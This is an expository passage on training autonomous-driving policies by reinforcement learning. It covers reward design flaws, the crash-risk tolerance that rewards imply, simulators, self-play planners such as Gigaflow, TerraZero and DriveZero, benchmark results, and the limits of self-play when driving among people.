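More driving does not help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers on RL for driving. They included every paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist venues. They studied ten in detail and usually had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

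They devised eight simple checks for finding flaws in a reward. Four look for outright faults:

- rewards for a way of driving rather than for its outcome;
- a worse drive that scores more than a better one;
- too much tolerance of risk;
- loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit.

The other four look for warning signs, which are missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

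Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which rewards or penalizes particular ways of driving. For example, the policy gained points for passing other vehicles, or lost points for changing lanes, leaving the middle of the lane or having the turn signal on. Shaping speeds up learning because it gives some guidance even to a car that has never reached its destination. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had this guarantee.

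One way to test whether a reward ranks drives sensibly is to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher total. One of these, from a 2019 study by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, gave a car travelling at 5 metres per second 4.9 points every tenth of a second and deducted 10 for a collision. A car that drove at that speed for ten seconds and then crashed could therefore collect 480 points, while a parked car lost 0.1 points every tenth of a second and finished a 50-second episode with −50.

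All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Trial and error catches obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one test environment. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design gets too little emphasis, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a widespread limitation.

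Even reasonable-looking reward terms can be flawed. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already do this for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

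The opposite approach is to keep the reward minimal, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues do with values of +1, −1 and 0. This avoids contradictory hints, but, as they note, a policy trained only to arrive safely may drive there backwards, sideways or in the oncoming lane. Some requirements can be handled outside the reward. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) keeps simple rewards for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and limits harsh manoeuvres by restricting the actions that the policy can choose. Traffic rules are harder to handle this way, and adding them to the reward creates new loopholes, such as the one that cars exploited at red lights in the simulation by Sisask and colleagues.

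### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues also measured how much danger a reward tolerates. They looked for the chance of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of staying put = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

With +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying put, this becomes:

0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), so p = 0.5

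The expected reward for driving is therefore positive whenever the crash risk is below 50%. At that threshold, the car completes one trip for every crash. If crashes happen halfway on average, it covers 1.5 trip lengths per crash, or 15 km for 10-km trips. For the threshold to match the US average of 800,000 km per police-reported crash, the penalty would have to be about 80,000 rather than 1.

None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such drivers and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the others were for road driving.

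This threshold concerns whether to drive at all, and a trained policy can be much safer than it requires. Even with the simple reward, a safer route or a longer wait has a higher expected reward if it carries no penalty. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues gave +1 for arriving and −0.75 for a collision. If a crash ended the trip, those values would justify setting off at a crash risk of up to 57%. Their trained cars crashed about once every 30 minutes, which is far less often than the threshold allows but far more often than human drivers crash.

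Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. An unskilled policy crashes so often that, under a heavy penalty, its best option is to stay still, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and rise to its proper value as the policy gets better. Designers could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one cloned from human data, but that would no longer be pure RL.

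### Why discounting favours haste

Discounting penalizes waiting even if the reward function has no term for time. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives after t decisions is multiplied by γ^t. Most RL systems use a γ below 1 because it makes learning easier. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their crash test because they regard it as part of the learning method rather than the task.

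Suppose an AV is waiting to turn left, γ is 0.99 and there are ten decisions a second. If it turns at once, it arrives after 5 seconds, or crashes after 2. If it lets the oncoming car pass, it arrives safely after 10 seconds. The discounted values are:

- arriving after 5 seconds: 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
- arriving after 10 seconds: 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
- crashing after 2 seconds: −0.99^20 ≈ −0.82

With a crash risk of q, turning at once is worth 0.61 × (1 − q) − 0.82 × q. This is more than 0.37 whenever q is below about 17%, so the policy should accept any crash risk below that to save five seconds. Without discounting, it should accept none. A γ of 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 2.4%, which is still far too high for a left turn.

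The length of a time step matters as much as γ. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had a known or probable γ of 0.99, but the time between decisions ranged from 33 milliseconds in a racing game to 2 seconds in a highway task. A reward 100 decisions ahead keeps 37% of its value in both, but 100 decisions take 3.3 seconds in the game and 200 seconds on the highway.

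A time limit may also teach a policy to hurry. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) gave cars 8 seconds to reach their goals because otherwise they could solve every scene by creeping forward. In simulated drives of about 9 seconds, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues found more collisions among cars with distant goals, which tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time.

### Trading pictures for boxes

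Simulation makes crashes harmless, but it helps RL only if it is fast. A rendered simulator such as CARLA draws the street as a camera would see it. An object-level simulator represents each road user as a box with a position, heading and speed, and roads as lines. It can run thousands of times faster, but the driving policy gets no practice in perception.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of rendered simulators as tens of frames per second. The table shows how long some simulators would take to produce the 960 million decisions between two police-reported crashes.

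| Simulator | What it represents | Steps per second | Time for 960 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Realistic images | Tens | About a year, at 30 |
| MetaDrive | Simpler images | 300 | 37 days |
| Nocturne (2022) | Objects | 2,000 | 5.6 days |
| Waymax (2023) | Objects | 319,000 | 50 minutes |
| GPUDrive (2024) | Objects | 200,000–500,000 in training | 32–80 minutes |
| PufferDrive | Objects | 320,000–745,000 | 21–50 minutes |

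Nocturne ran on ordinary processors. Its successors are fast mostly because they run many scenes in parallel, often on graphics processors (GPUs). In tests by Fu and colleagues, one Waymax step took 131 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 0.75 milliseconds on a GPU. The GPU could advance 16 scenes together in 2.48 milliseconds. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) also reduced computation by removing unneeded points from straight road lines and by checking for collisions only between objects close enough to touch.

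These speeds are not strictly comparable, because the simulators count steps differently. GPUDrive's peak of 2.3 million steps per second includes every car, cyclist and pedestrian, even parked cars. The peak on randomly chosen scenes was about 200,000 when counting only road users that had somewhere to go, although training on some hardware went faster. Wu and colleagues, who built a competing simulator, measured GPUDrive at only 11,000 to 22,000 steps per second in their own setup. They also measured the table's figures for PufferDrive, which runs its simulation on CPUs and its policy on a GPU. Even at 11,000 steps per second, 960 million steps take about a day.

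The amount of experience a simulation produces also depends on how many cars are learning. A typical GPUDrive scene contains about 11 road users that need to move. A policy that drives all of them gains experience from each, while a policy that drives only one car, with the rest following recordings, gains experience from that car alone.

From about 2024, the amount of experience was no longer the main obstacle to training a planner by RL. Kazemkhani and colleagues trained cars to reach their goals in ten recorded scenes, with 95% success, in under 3 minutes, a task that took about 10 hours in Nocturne. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained on 20 billion steps of experience, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. An earlier study they use for comparison needed five days for 140 million steps.

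That speed does not extend to learning from camera images, and fast simulation can still be unrealistic. Sisask and colleagues found that cars in PufferDrive took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, because otherwise their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which has more complex vehicle physics. Nocturne's first version left out traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. GPUDrive did not properly represent lanes when it was released, which made it hard to write a reward for staying in one.

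### Why a recording is a poor practice partner

A faster simulator does not make the other drivers more realistic. The easiest way to supply traffic is log replay, which repeats the recorded movements of other cars, so they can't respond to the car that is learning.

At the left turn, a policy trained this way can learn to judge a gap, but it can't learn that edging forward sometimes persuades a driver to slow down, or that a driver who has slowed may change their mind. Replay can also penalise good driving. If the learner brakes for a pedestrian when the recorded driver did not, the car behind may hit it, and a reward that penalises every contact will then discourage braking. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found many collisions and unsafe interactions under log replay when the tested car departed from its recorded path, and far fewer in the same scenes with traffic models that could react.

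Recordings also have gaps. The Waymo data contains only what the recording car's sensors detected, so vehicles can disappear behind a truck and reappear later. Vinitsky and colleagues used only vehicles that were visible at the start of each scene, so that cars would not suddenly appear in the learner's path.

Researchers have still had reasons to use replay. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) points out that a replayed scene always has a solution, because the learner can roughly follow the original driver. It adds that hand-written traffic is unlikely to cover the variety of human behaviour, and that a learner can exploit overly careful traffic. For example, it might discover that it can cut in anywhere because everyone else will brake. Fu and colleagues likewise warn that RL can overfit to simulated drivers, learning to exploit their habits rather than to drive well.

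*DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately replays the other cars' recorded movements. Its reward compares the learner with the recorded driver at every step, and the recorded path would stop being a sensible target if the other cars reacted. This reward gives the policy frequent feedback, but it makes the human demonstration part of the training signal, so the method is not pure RL. It also keeps the learner close to situations where a recording remains a fair guide, which are the situations where it needs RL least.

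The evidence that reactive traffic trains better policies is modest. *SimScale* (2025) generated extra training scenes for planners that drive from camera images. With two different networks, planners trained on reactive scenes scored 44.4 and 46.7, compared with 43.7 and 45.6 for non-reactive scenes, even though there were fewer reactive scenes. These planners learned from example paths rather than by trial and error, so the result is only indirect evidence about RL. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) offers a closer comparison. Policies trained by self-play, with some guidance from human data, did 3% better among replayed human traffic than policies that had trained in that same kind of traffic.

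Cloning the other drivers from human data brings back the weaknesses of imitation. In *ReactSim-Bench*, SMART and other models that closely matched recorded traffic had many more collisions once the tested car left its recorded path. CAT-K fine-tuning made SMART more realistic but slightly worse at reacting. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* describes this as a cold-start problem, because training realistic drivers requires realistic drivers to train with. Self-play, used in Gigaflow and TerraZero, avoids this problem by training the traffic along with the policy. The resulting drivers react, but the method itself doesn't make them react as people would.

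## Learning to drive by self-play, without human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play on a very large scale in Gigaflow. They trained their policy without any human driving data, yet it beat planners built for three benchmarks.

### Traffic made of copies

Gigaflow used eight maps of synthetic towns, with 136 km of road in total. The simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored them into 128 variants. In each simulated world, it placed up to 150 road users at random positions, facing random directions, and gave each a random destination with up to three waypoints on the way. The crowded roads produced traffic jams, merges and contested left turns without any scripted encounters.

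A single small network controlled all the vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds, it received each vehicle's own state, the nearby road layout, and the positions, speeds and sizes of the 20 nearest road users. It then chose one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways changes in acceleration for that vehicle.

Identical drivers would have been easy to predict, so the team varied their priorities by drawing separate reward weights for each road user at the start of every episode. The basic penalty for a collision, for example, ranged from 0 to 3, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The network received the weights of the vehicle it was driving but not those of the others. At the left turn, the oncoming car might have almost no penalty for crashing, and the network driving the turning car could infer this only from the oncoming car's movements.

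Some of the resulting drivers ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The simulator also occasionally blinded up to 5% of road users to other vehicles, and caused up to 10% to brake hard for no reason. When the researchers later scripted the oncoming car at a left turn, the trained policy turned if that car yielded and waited if it did not.

Discounting future rewards encourages the policy to hurry, so red lights in the simulator were limited to 10 seconds so that running one would save little time. The team reports that the trained policy still waits at the much longer lights it sometimes encounters in benchmarks.

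### How the policy improves

Gigaflow trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that alternates between driving and updating the policy. As in Wayve's experiment, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward. An action's advantage, A, is the reward that followed it minus this estimate.

A single batch of experience can be misleading, so PPO limits how far the policy moves in response to it. For each action, the update tries to increase this quantity:

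min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the policy collected the data, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the policy had a 0.10 probability of edging into a junction, did so, and the result was better than expected. Raising that probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further in this update. If edging forward keeps working, later batches can raise the probability more.

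Most driving experience contributes almost nothing to this update. A car on an empty, straight road collects almost exactly the reward the critic predicts, so its advantage is close to zero. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest advantage. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed, from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter trial runs, a policy trained without the filter also drove worse, and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, routine driving dominates the usual loss.

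A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. That is about 180 times the distance in the Waymo recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used for cloning. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

Difficult manoeuvres took most of that experience to learn. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights. Early in training, only cars making the right turn got through. Cars making left turns and U-turns learned to get through later, and all the cars succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps.

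### A "minimalistic" reward with nine terms

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic", but its formula adds up nine terms:

- reaching waypoints and the destination;
- colliding;
- leaving the road;
- accelerating or braking harshly;
- keeping to the lane and its direction;
- moving forward at more than a walking pace;
- reversing;
- crossing a stop line on red;
- a small charge for each step spent moving.

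Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies on a "complex" reward modelled on this one. They contrast it with a simple reward that covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road.

The reward is minimal in that no term refers to what a human did or prescribes a particular manoeuvre. But several terms reward a way of driving rather than its outcome, which is one of the faults Knox and colleagues look for. The team found that the term for forward speed made early training faster and helped avoid gridlock, so it serves partly as a training aid. Randomising the weights during training makes it less important to find one perfect balance, but someone still has to choose the range for each weight and then pick the values for the car that will actually drive.

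The simulator also took a lot of human work. As the policy improved, rare software bugs came to cause most of the remaining collisions. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the crashes and fixed the errors they found.

### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested one trained policy on all three benchmarks without further training.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
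|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 (hand-written expert) |
| nuPlan val14, reactive | 93.8 | 92.2 (Diffusion-ES) |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% (cloned policy) |
| Waymax, scenes where the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% (cloned policy) |

The training maps were variants of CARLA's towns, so only the nuPlan and Waymax tests used unfamiliar road networks. The CARLA routes include the older longest6 benchmark rather than longest6 v2, which has faster traffic.

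Waymax recorded 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team examined each one. They blamed 55.6% on the IDM cars, some of which swerved into the tested car. In another 41.7%, the car was already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began. They judged the remaining five collisions (2.7%) to be avoidable and the policy's fault. On val14, they blamed none of the 15 collisions on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights.

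The team judged its own policy, although it published videos of the collisions. Faulty starting positions affect every planner, so they cannot explain why the cloned policy crashed ten times as often, but they do suggest that little room is left for improvement on these tests.

### 17.5 years between incidents

In another test, Gigaflow's cars averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, before colliding or leaving the road. That is more than 3.5 times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States.

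The two distances come from very different traffic. Every other vehicle in the simulation ran a copy of the same policy, and all the copies were set to drive safely. The researchers also removed random errors in vehicle control, used CARLA's ordinary traffic lights and let the policy make 15 decisions a second. Each car treated itself and others as slightly larger than they were, which added a safety margin.

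The Waymax results give a rough idea of how much this matters. The 44,097 scenes last 8 seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. Waymo chose these scenes for their interactions, which makes them harder than average, and sensor errors or odd IDM behaviour contributed to the collisions. Even so, 20 hours is far shorter than 17.5 years. The longer figure reflects how well the copies have learned to avoid one another, so it can't be used to estimate safety among people.

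### TerraZero: harder scenes

Gigaflow's training worlds contained only other copies of the driving policy and stationary boxes, with no explicit roadworks, crash sites or jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, added these hazards in TerraZero. Their simulator uses road maps from real datasets but not the recorded driving. It places vehicles at random, then adds traffic cones, road workers, parked and crashed vehicles, and jaywalkers.

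The moving traffic also includes cars that follow IDM or a more elaborate rule-based planner, partly to stop the copies from settling into habits that work only among themselves. The reward follows Gigaflow's, again with random weights. The simulator also hides the destination from 30% of the vehicles, so the policy has to learn to drive sensibly without knowing it.

The resulting planner has about 3.5 million parameters and scored 94.19 on val14. On interPlan, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the harder training scenes, which is plausible given its size. The policy had trained with cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers throughout, so it had already encountered the kinds of hazards that interPlan tests.

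In a separate experiment, the team trained policies on different sets of maps and tested each on the others. A policy trained on only five synthetic CARLA towns averaged 0.720 for realism, compared with 0.731 for the best policy, which was trained on Waymo's maps. Policies trained only on right-hand traffic could also drive in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Each comparison used only about 100 scenes, but the small differences suggest that random variation in training can make up for having few maps.

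### DriveZero: pure RL with little need for self-play

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team led by Hao He at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi trained a planner called DriveRL by pure RL, mostly without self-play. DriveRL drove one car in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan. In half the simulated worlds, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the other half they followed IDM. The team occasionally made a car ahead do an emergency stop, because recordings contain few of these.

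The recordings also supplied the goals. DriveRL earned a bonus for coming within 1.5 metres of a place the human driver later reached, or of a nearby point on the lane. It received no reward for following the human's path, so the training was still pure RL, but the human's choice of route shaped the task more than in Gigaflow.

DriveRL scored 94.25 on val14, slightly above TerraZero. In later versions, the policy also drove up to ten other vehicles during training. Across six nuPlan tests, the best self-play version averaged 93.11, compared with 93.01 for the original. Three other versions, with extra disturbances or altered training data, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. The comparison is imperfect because the self-play runs used fewer simulated worlds and more updates, but it shows no consistent gain from self-play.

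The Xiaomi team attributes this result to the benchmark, where the other cars replay recordings or follow IDM and more natural interaction earns no extra points. This explanation is reasonable, and the team did choose self-play for its road vehicles, but it has not published a test showing that self-play works better on the road. On nuPlan, most of the benefit seems to come from practising in closed loop with a suitable reward, regardless of how the other cars are controlled.

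### How the planners compare

The table shows reactive val14 scores and scores on interPlan's 80 scenes. DriveRL's score comes from *DriveZero*, and the others come from Wu and colleagues, who took some from earlier papers.

| Planner | Method | val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL | RL | 94.25 | – |
| TerraZero | RL | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| Gigaflow | RL | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive with rule-based scoring | Imitation and rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
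| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | Rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | Rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 82.05 | – |
| IDM | Rules | 77.33 | 31 |

On val14, the best planner trained only by imitation scores almost nine points below TerraZero. Most of that gap disappears when a rule-based scorer chooses among FlowDrive's proposed paths. The imitation-trained network evidently produces good paths but often fails to pick the best one. On interPlan, the same scorer adds only seven points, and FlowDrive remains far behind TerraZero.

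The gap is smaller on the larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, where TerraZero scores 71.31 and Flow Planner, trained by imitation, scores 61.82. RL alone does not guarantee a good result, since a PPO policy from Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1 on the 80 scenes, about the same as PDM-Closed.

Differences of a few tenths between the top scores mean little. Wu and colleagues list a val14 score of 90.60 for CaRL, the RL planner by Jaeger and colleagues, while *DriveZero* lists 93.12. This 2.52-point discrepancy is several times the gap between the three leading planners. TerraZero's team also adjusted the policy's reward weights for each benchmark, without retraining the network.

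### What a val14 score shows

All three leading RL planners beat the recorded human drive, but this does not show that they drive better than people. In the reactive test, the human's car repeats its recorded path while IDM controls the other vehicles. If an IDM car brakes where its original driver did not, the replayed car may hit it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

*DriveZero* reports that the human drive scores 93.53 when the other vehicles also follow their recordings, compared with 80.32 in the paper's reactive test. DriveRL still scores higher with replayed traffic, at 95.16, but by less than two points. No person responds to the tested car in either version.

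A planner also needs little interaction with other vehicles to score high on val14. PDM-Closed predicts that every other vehicle will keep its current speed, generates 15 ways to follow the lane and picks the one with the best score. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that it scores 92.13 on val14 even though it cannot change lanes. They conclude that lane following with a collision check is nearly enough to solve the benchmark.

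An improvement in driving can lower a nuPlan score. Neither DriveRL's normal reward nor nuPlan's score accounts for red lights. In one experiment, the Xiaomi team added a reward for obeying them, and violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the recorded human obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

RL has an advantage on tests like these because its reward can closely match the benchmark's scoring criteria. DriveRL's reward, for instance, includes comfort, time gaps and speeding, which all count towards the nuPlan score. An imitation-trained planner learns to match a human driver, who was not trying to maximize that score. RL's advantage reflects better driving if the benchmark measures what passengers and other road users need, but it does not always do so, as in the case of red lights.

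TerraZero and DriveRL both trained with IDM cars, the same kind of traffic used in the reactive test. Gigaflow did not train with them, so its score of 93.8 is better evidence that a policy can cope with unfamiliar traffic.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested this more directly. They selected 1,000 Waymo scenes with a lot of interaction and varied the model that drove the other vehicles. A self-play policy trained on their simple reward scored 59.5 out of 100 when a policy of the same kind drove the traffic. Its score fell to 47.2 with SMART, the model cloned from human driving, to 45.1 with IDM, and to 37.1 with replayed human traffic.

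Some traffic is harder for any planner, so a lower score alone does not prove that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. PDM-Closed also scored lower with IDM and replayed traffic than among self-play drivers. With SMART traffic, though, it scored slightly higher (30.4 compared with 29.2), while the self-play policy lost 12 points. That contrast is good evidence of overfitting. The self-play policy still beat PDM-Closed in all four kinds of traffic, so what it had learned was also useful in traffic not made up of its own copies.

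### Does it drive like a person?

On the 2023 version of WOSAC, which measures realism, Gigaflow scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632. The best imitation model in the comparison by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues scored 0.659, and a copy of the recorded future scores 0.722. Gigaflow beat several older imitation models, including one based on Waymo's Wayformer, which scored 0.575.

A policy that keeps every road user stationary already scores 0.501, so the differences between these scores are more significant than they look. Gigaflow also relied on a simple script to move the pedestrians, and the team added random noise to all positions to imitate sensor error, which raised the score.

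Wu and colleagues compared TerraZero with newer models on the 2024 version. For vehicles, TerraZero scored 0.740, between SMART at 0.720 and SMART with CAT-K fine-tuning at 0.766. SMART's score may understate what cloning can do, since Zhang and colleagues reported 0.758 for their own cloned version. SPACeR, which combines self-play with a model of human driving, scored 0.741 for vehicles, almost the same as TerraZero. The gap was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, where TerraZero scored 0.688 and SPACeR 0.729.

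TerraZero's self-play produced traffic that broadly resembles human traffic and has few crashes. Its vehicles collided in 0.6% of cases, compared with 6% for those driven by CAT-K, a model trained to imitate human drivers. But CAT-K was much better at reproducing where people actually went. The closest of its simulated futures was on average 1.47 metres from the recorded one, compared with 6.07 metres for TerraZero.

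### From boxes to camera images

All the planners so far received the exact positions of the vehicles around them. To use such a planner in a car, developers can connect it to a separate perception system. They can also use distillation, in which the planner serves as a teacher for a policy that drives from camera images.

Distillation is a form of imitation in which the demonstrator is a policy trained by RL. This makes DAgger much more practical, because a trained policy can label millions of awkward situations in simulation with little effort. Rowe and colleagues (2026) use this approach in GigaPixel, the system described in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Their camera policy drives in a simplified rendered world, and a teacher with object-level information supplies the correct actions. They found that the camera policy improved in proportion to the amount of self-play training.

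*DriveZero* summarises other teams' approaches. TerraTransfer, also from 2026, starts with a self-play policy that uses object-level input, then trains an image-processing network to match that policy, without using recorded human paths as targets. Pictura has no earlier policy to match and runs self-play directly on camera-like images, which requires a very fast renderer.

The Xiaomi team's camera planner, DriveZero, learns from real photographs and never drives during training. Each recorded moment includes camera images and the positions of nearby objects. DriveRL uses the positions to produce a four-second path, and DriveZero learns to produce a similar path from the images. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, and training corrects only the one closest to DriveRL's, so the others can represent different choices. A separate part of the network learns to predict each path's benchmark score.

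A further experiment compared human and RL-generated paths as training targets on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in traffic that does not react. Training on human paths gave a score of 93.92, and training on DriveRL's paths gave 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 when the training targets also included DriveRL's paths for other routes from the same starting point. Human recordings lack these examples because each one shows only the route the driver took. DriveRL's paths were no better than human ones as training targets on the original route, so its main advantage as a teacher was that it could supply the missing examples.

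With extra simulated scenes, DriveZero reached 95.3 on NAVSIM, just above the human drivers' 94.8. It did less well on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test that reconstructs real streets as realistic images, where it completed 54.5% of its routes on average and scored 46.6 out of 100. GigaPixel scored 38.5, and the best imitation-trained planner in the comparison scored 38.1. RL teachers have produced the strongest camera policies on this test, but these policies still drive far less reliably than one would expect from the scores of object-level planners.

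### Tests on real roads

All work on Gigaflow has been in simulation, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real driving cannot be made until there are methods for transferring the policy to physical cars. Wu and colleagues also leave this transfer to future work, and warn that randomly varying the simulated vehicle dynamics does not fully account for real tyres and suspension.

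The Xiaomi team has driven a small fleet of vehicles with DriveRL in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. For this version, the team turned on self-play and set up the training scenes from its own driving logs. It also mixed in the imperfect output of a real perception system so the policy would learn to cope with missing or misplaced objects. On the road, separate modules detect other vehicles, map the lanes and supply the route. The vehicles do not use the DriveZero camera planner.

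This is direct evidence that a policy trained by pure RL with self-play can control a car among human drivers. But *DriveZero* provides only a demonstration video and doesn't report distance driven, number of interventions or collision rate, so readers can't tell whether the policy drives more safely than one trained on human data.

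## What a policy learns about other drivers when they are copies of itself

Cornelisse and colleagues point out that self-play, in which a program practises only against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and Stratego without learning from human games. Driving policies trained by self-play also do well among their own copies, but the reason self-play works against human opponents in Go does not apply on the road.

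### When practice against copies is enough

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose self-play settles into a Nash equilibrium in which strategy x earns v points on average against strategy y, which therefore earns −v. Because y is the best reply to x, no other strategy can earn more than −v against x, so x earns at least v on average against any opponent, including people the program has never met. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains that it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, because every equilibrium strategy in these games has this guarantee.

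The argument depends on the players having opposite interests. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The program chooses a move that leads to 8 points if the human plays well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

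Driving mixes competition and cooperation. Two drivers have their own destinations and may compete for the same piece of road, but a crash is bad for both. If an oncoming driver does something unexpected, the AV may lose as much as that driver does.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

Suppose a row of parked cars leaves room for only one vehicle, and two cars arrive from opposite ends. Each driver can go or yield. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them.

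| This driver | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | −10 | 2 |
| Yields | 1 | 0 |

A driver who yields to a car that goes gets through a little later, which is worth 1. If both yield, neither gets through. Let q be the probability that the other driver goes. The expected payoffs are:

- going: 2 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 2 − 12q
- yielding: 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = q

Going is better only when 2 − 12q is more than q, which means when q is below 2/13, or about 15%.

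As at the left turn, the game is stable when one car goes and the other yields. The two drivers average 1.5 points each, whichever goes first. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 2/13 and averages only about 0.15 points, so drivers do much better with a shared convention about who goes first.

Copies of one policy can learn such a convention because the two cars see the gap from different places. For example, they might learn that the car nearer the gap goes first. The nearer car then meets only cars that yield, so it learns to go. Suppose an AV trained this way is nearer the gap and meets a person who follows a different convention, in which the car with no parked vehicles on its own side goes first. If that person goes 90% of the time, going is worth 2 − 12 × 0.9 = −8.8 to the AV, and yielding is worth 0.9.

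When the two drivers follow different conventions and these favour different cars, half the time both go and crash, and half the time both wait. Each driver then averages −5 points, compared with 1.5 when they share a convention.

Mistakes are easier to correct in a real encounter than in this game because the cars approach over several seconds. A policy that acts as if the other car will yield can still brake when that car keeps going. Whether it brakes in time depends on whether its training included cars that didn't yield.

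### Cooks who get in each other's way

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both receive the same 20 points for each soup, so they have no reason to compete.

The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They divided the recordings into two sets and cloned a model of human play from each. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing. The researchers then compared agents trained with the first model to agents trained by self-play and agents trained together in a population.

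The self-play agents scored very well with each other but much worse with the stand-in human. With the stand-in, they struggled to match even a cloned model. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the stand-in, and the self-play agents fell far short of its score. Training in a population did not solve the problem.

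They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest the advantage was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the cloned model could not do.

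One kitchen was close to the narrow-gap game. The cooks had to walk around a ring, and for any given task the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction. People didn't favor either direction, so the agents often collided with them and kept doing so until the person gave way.

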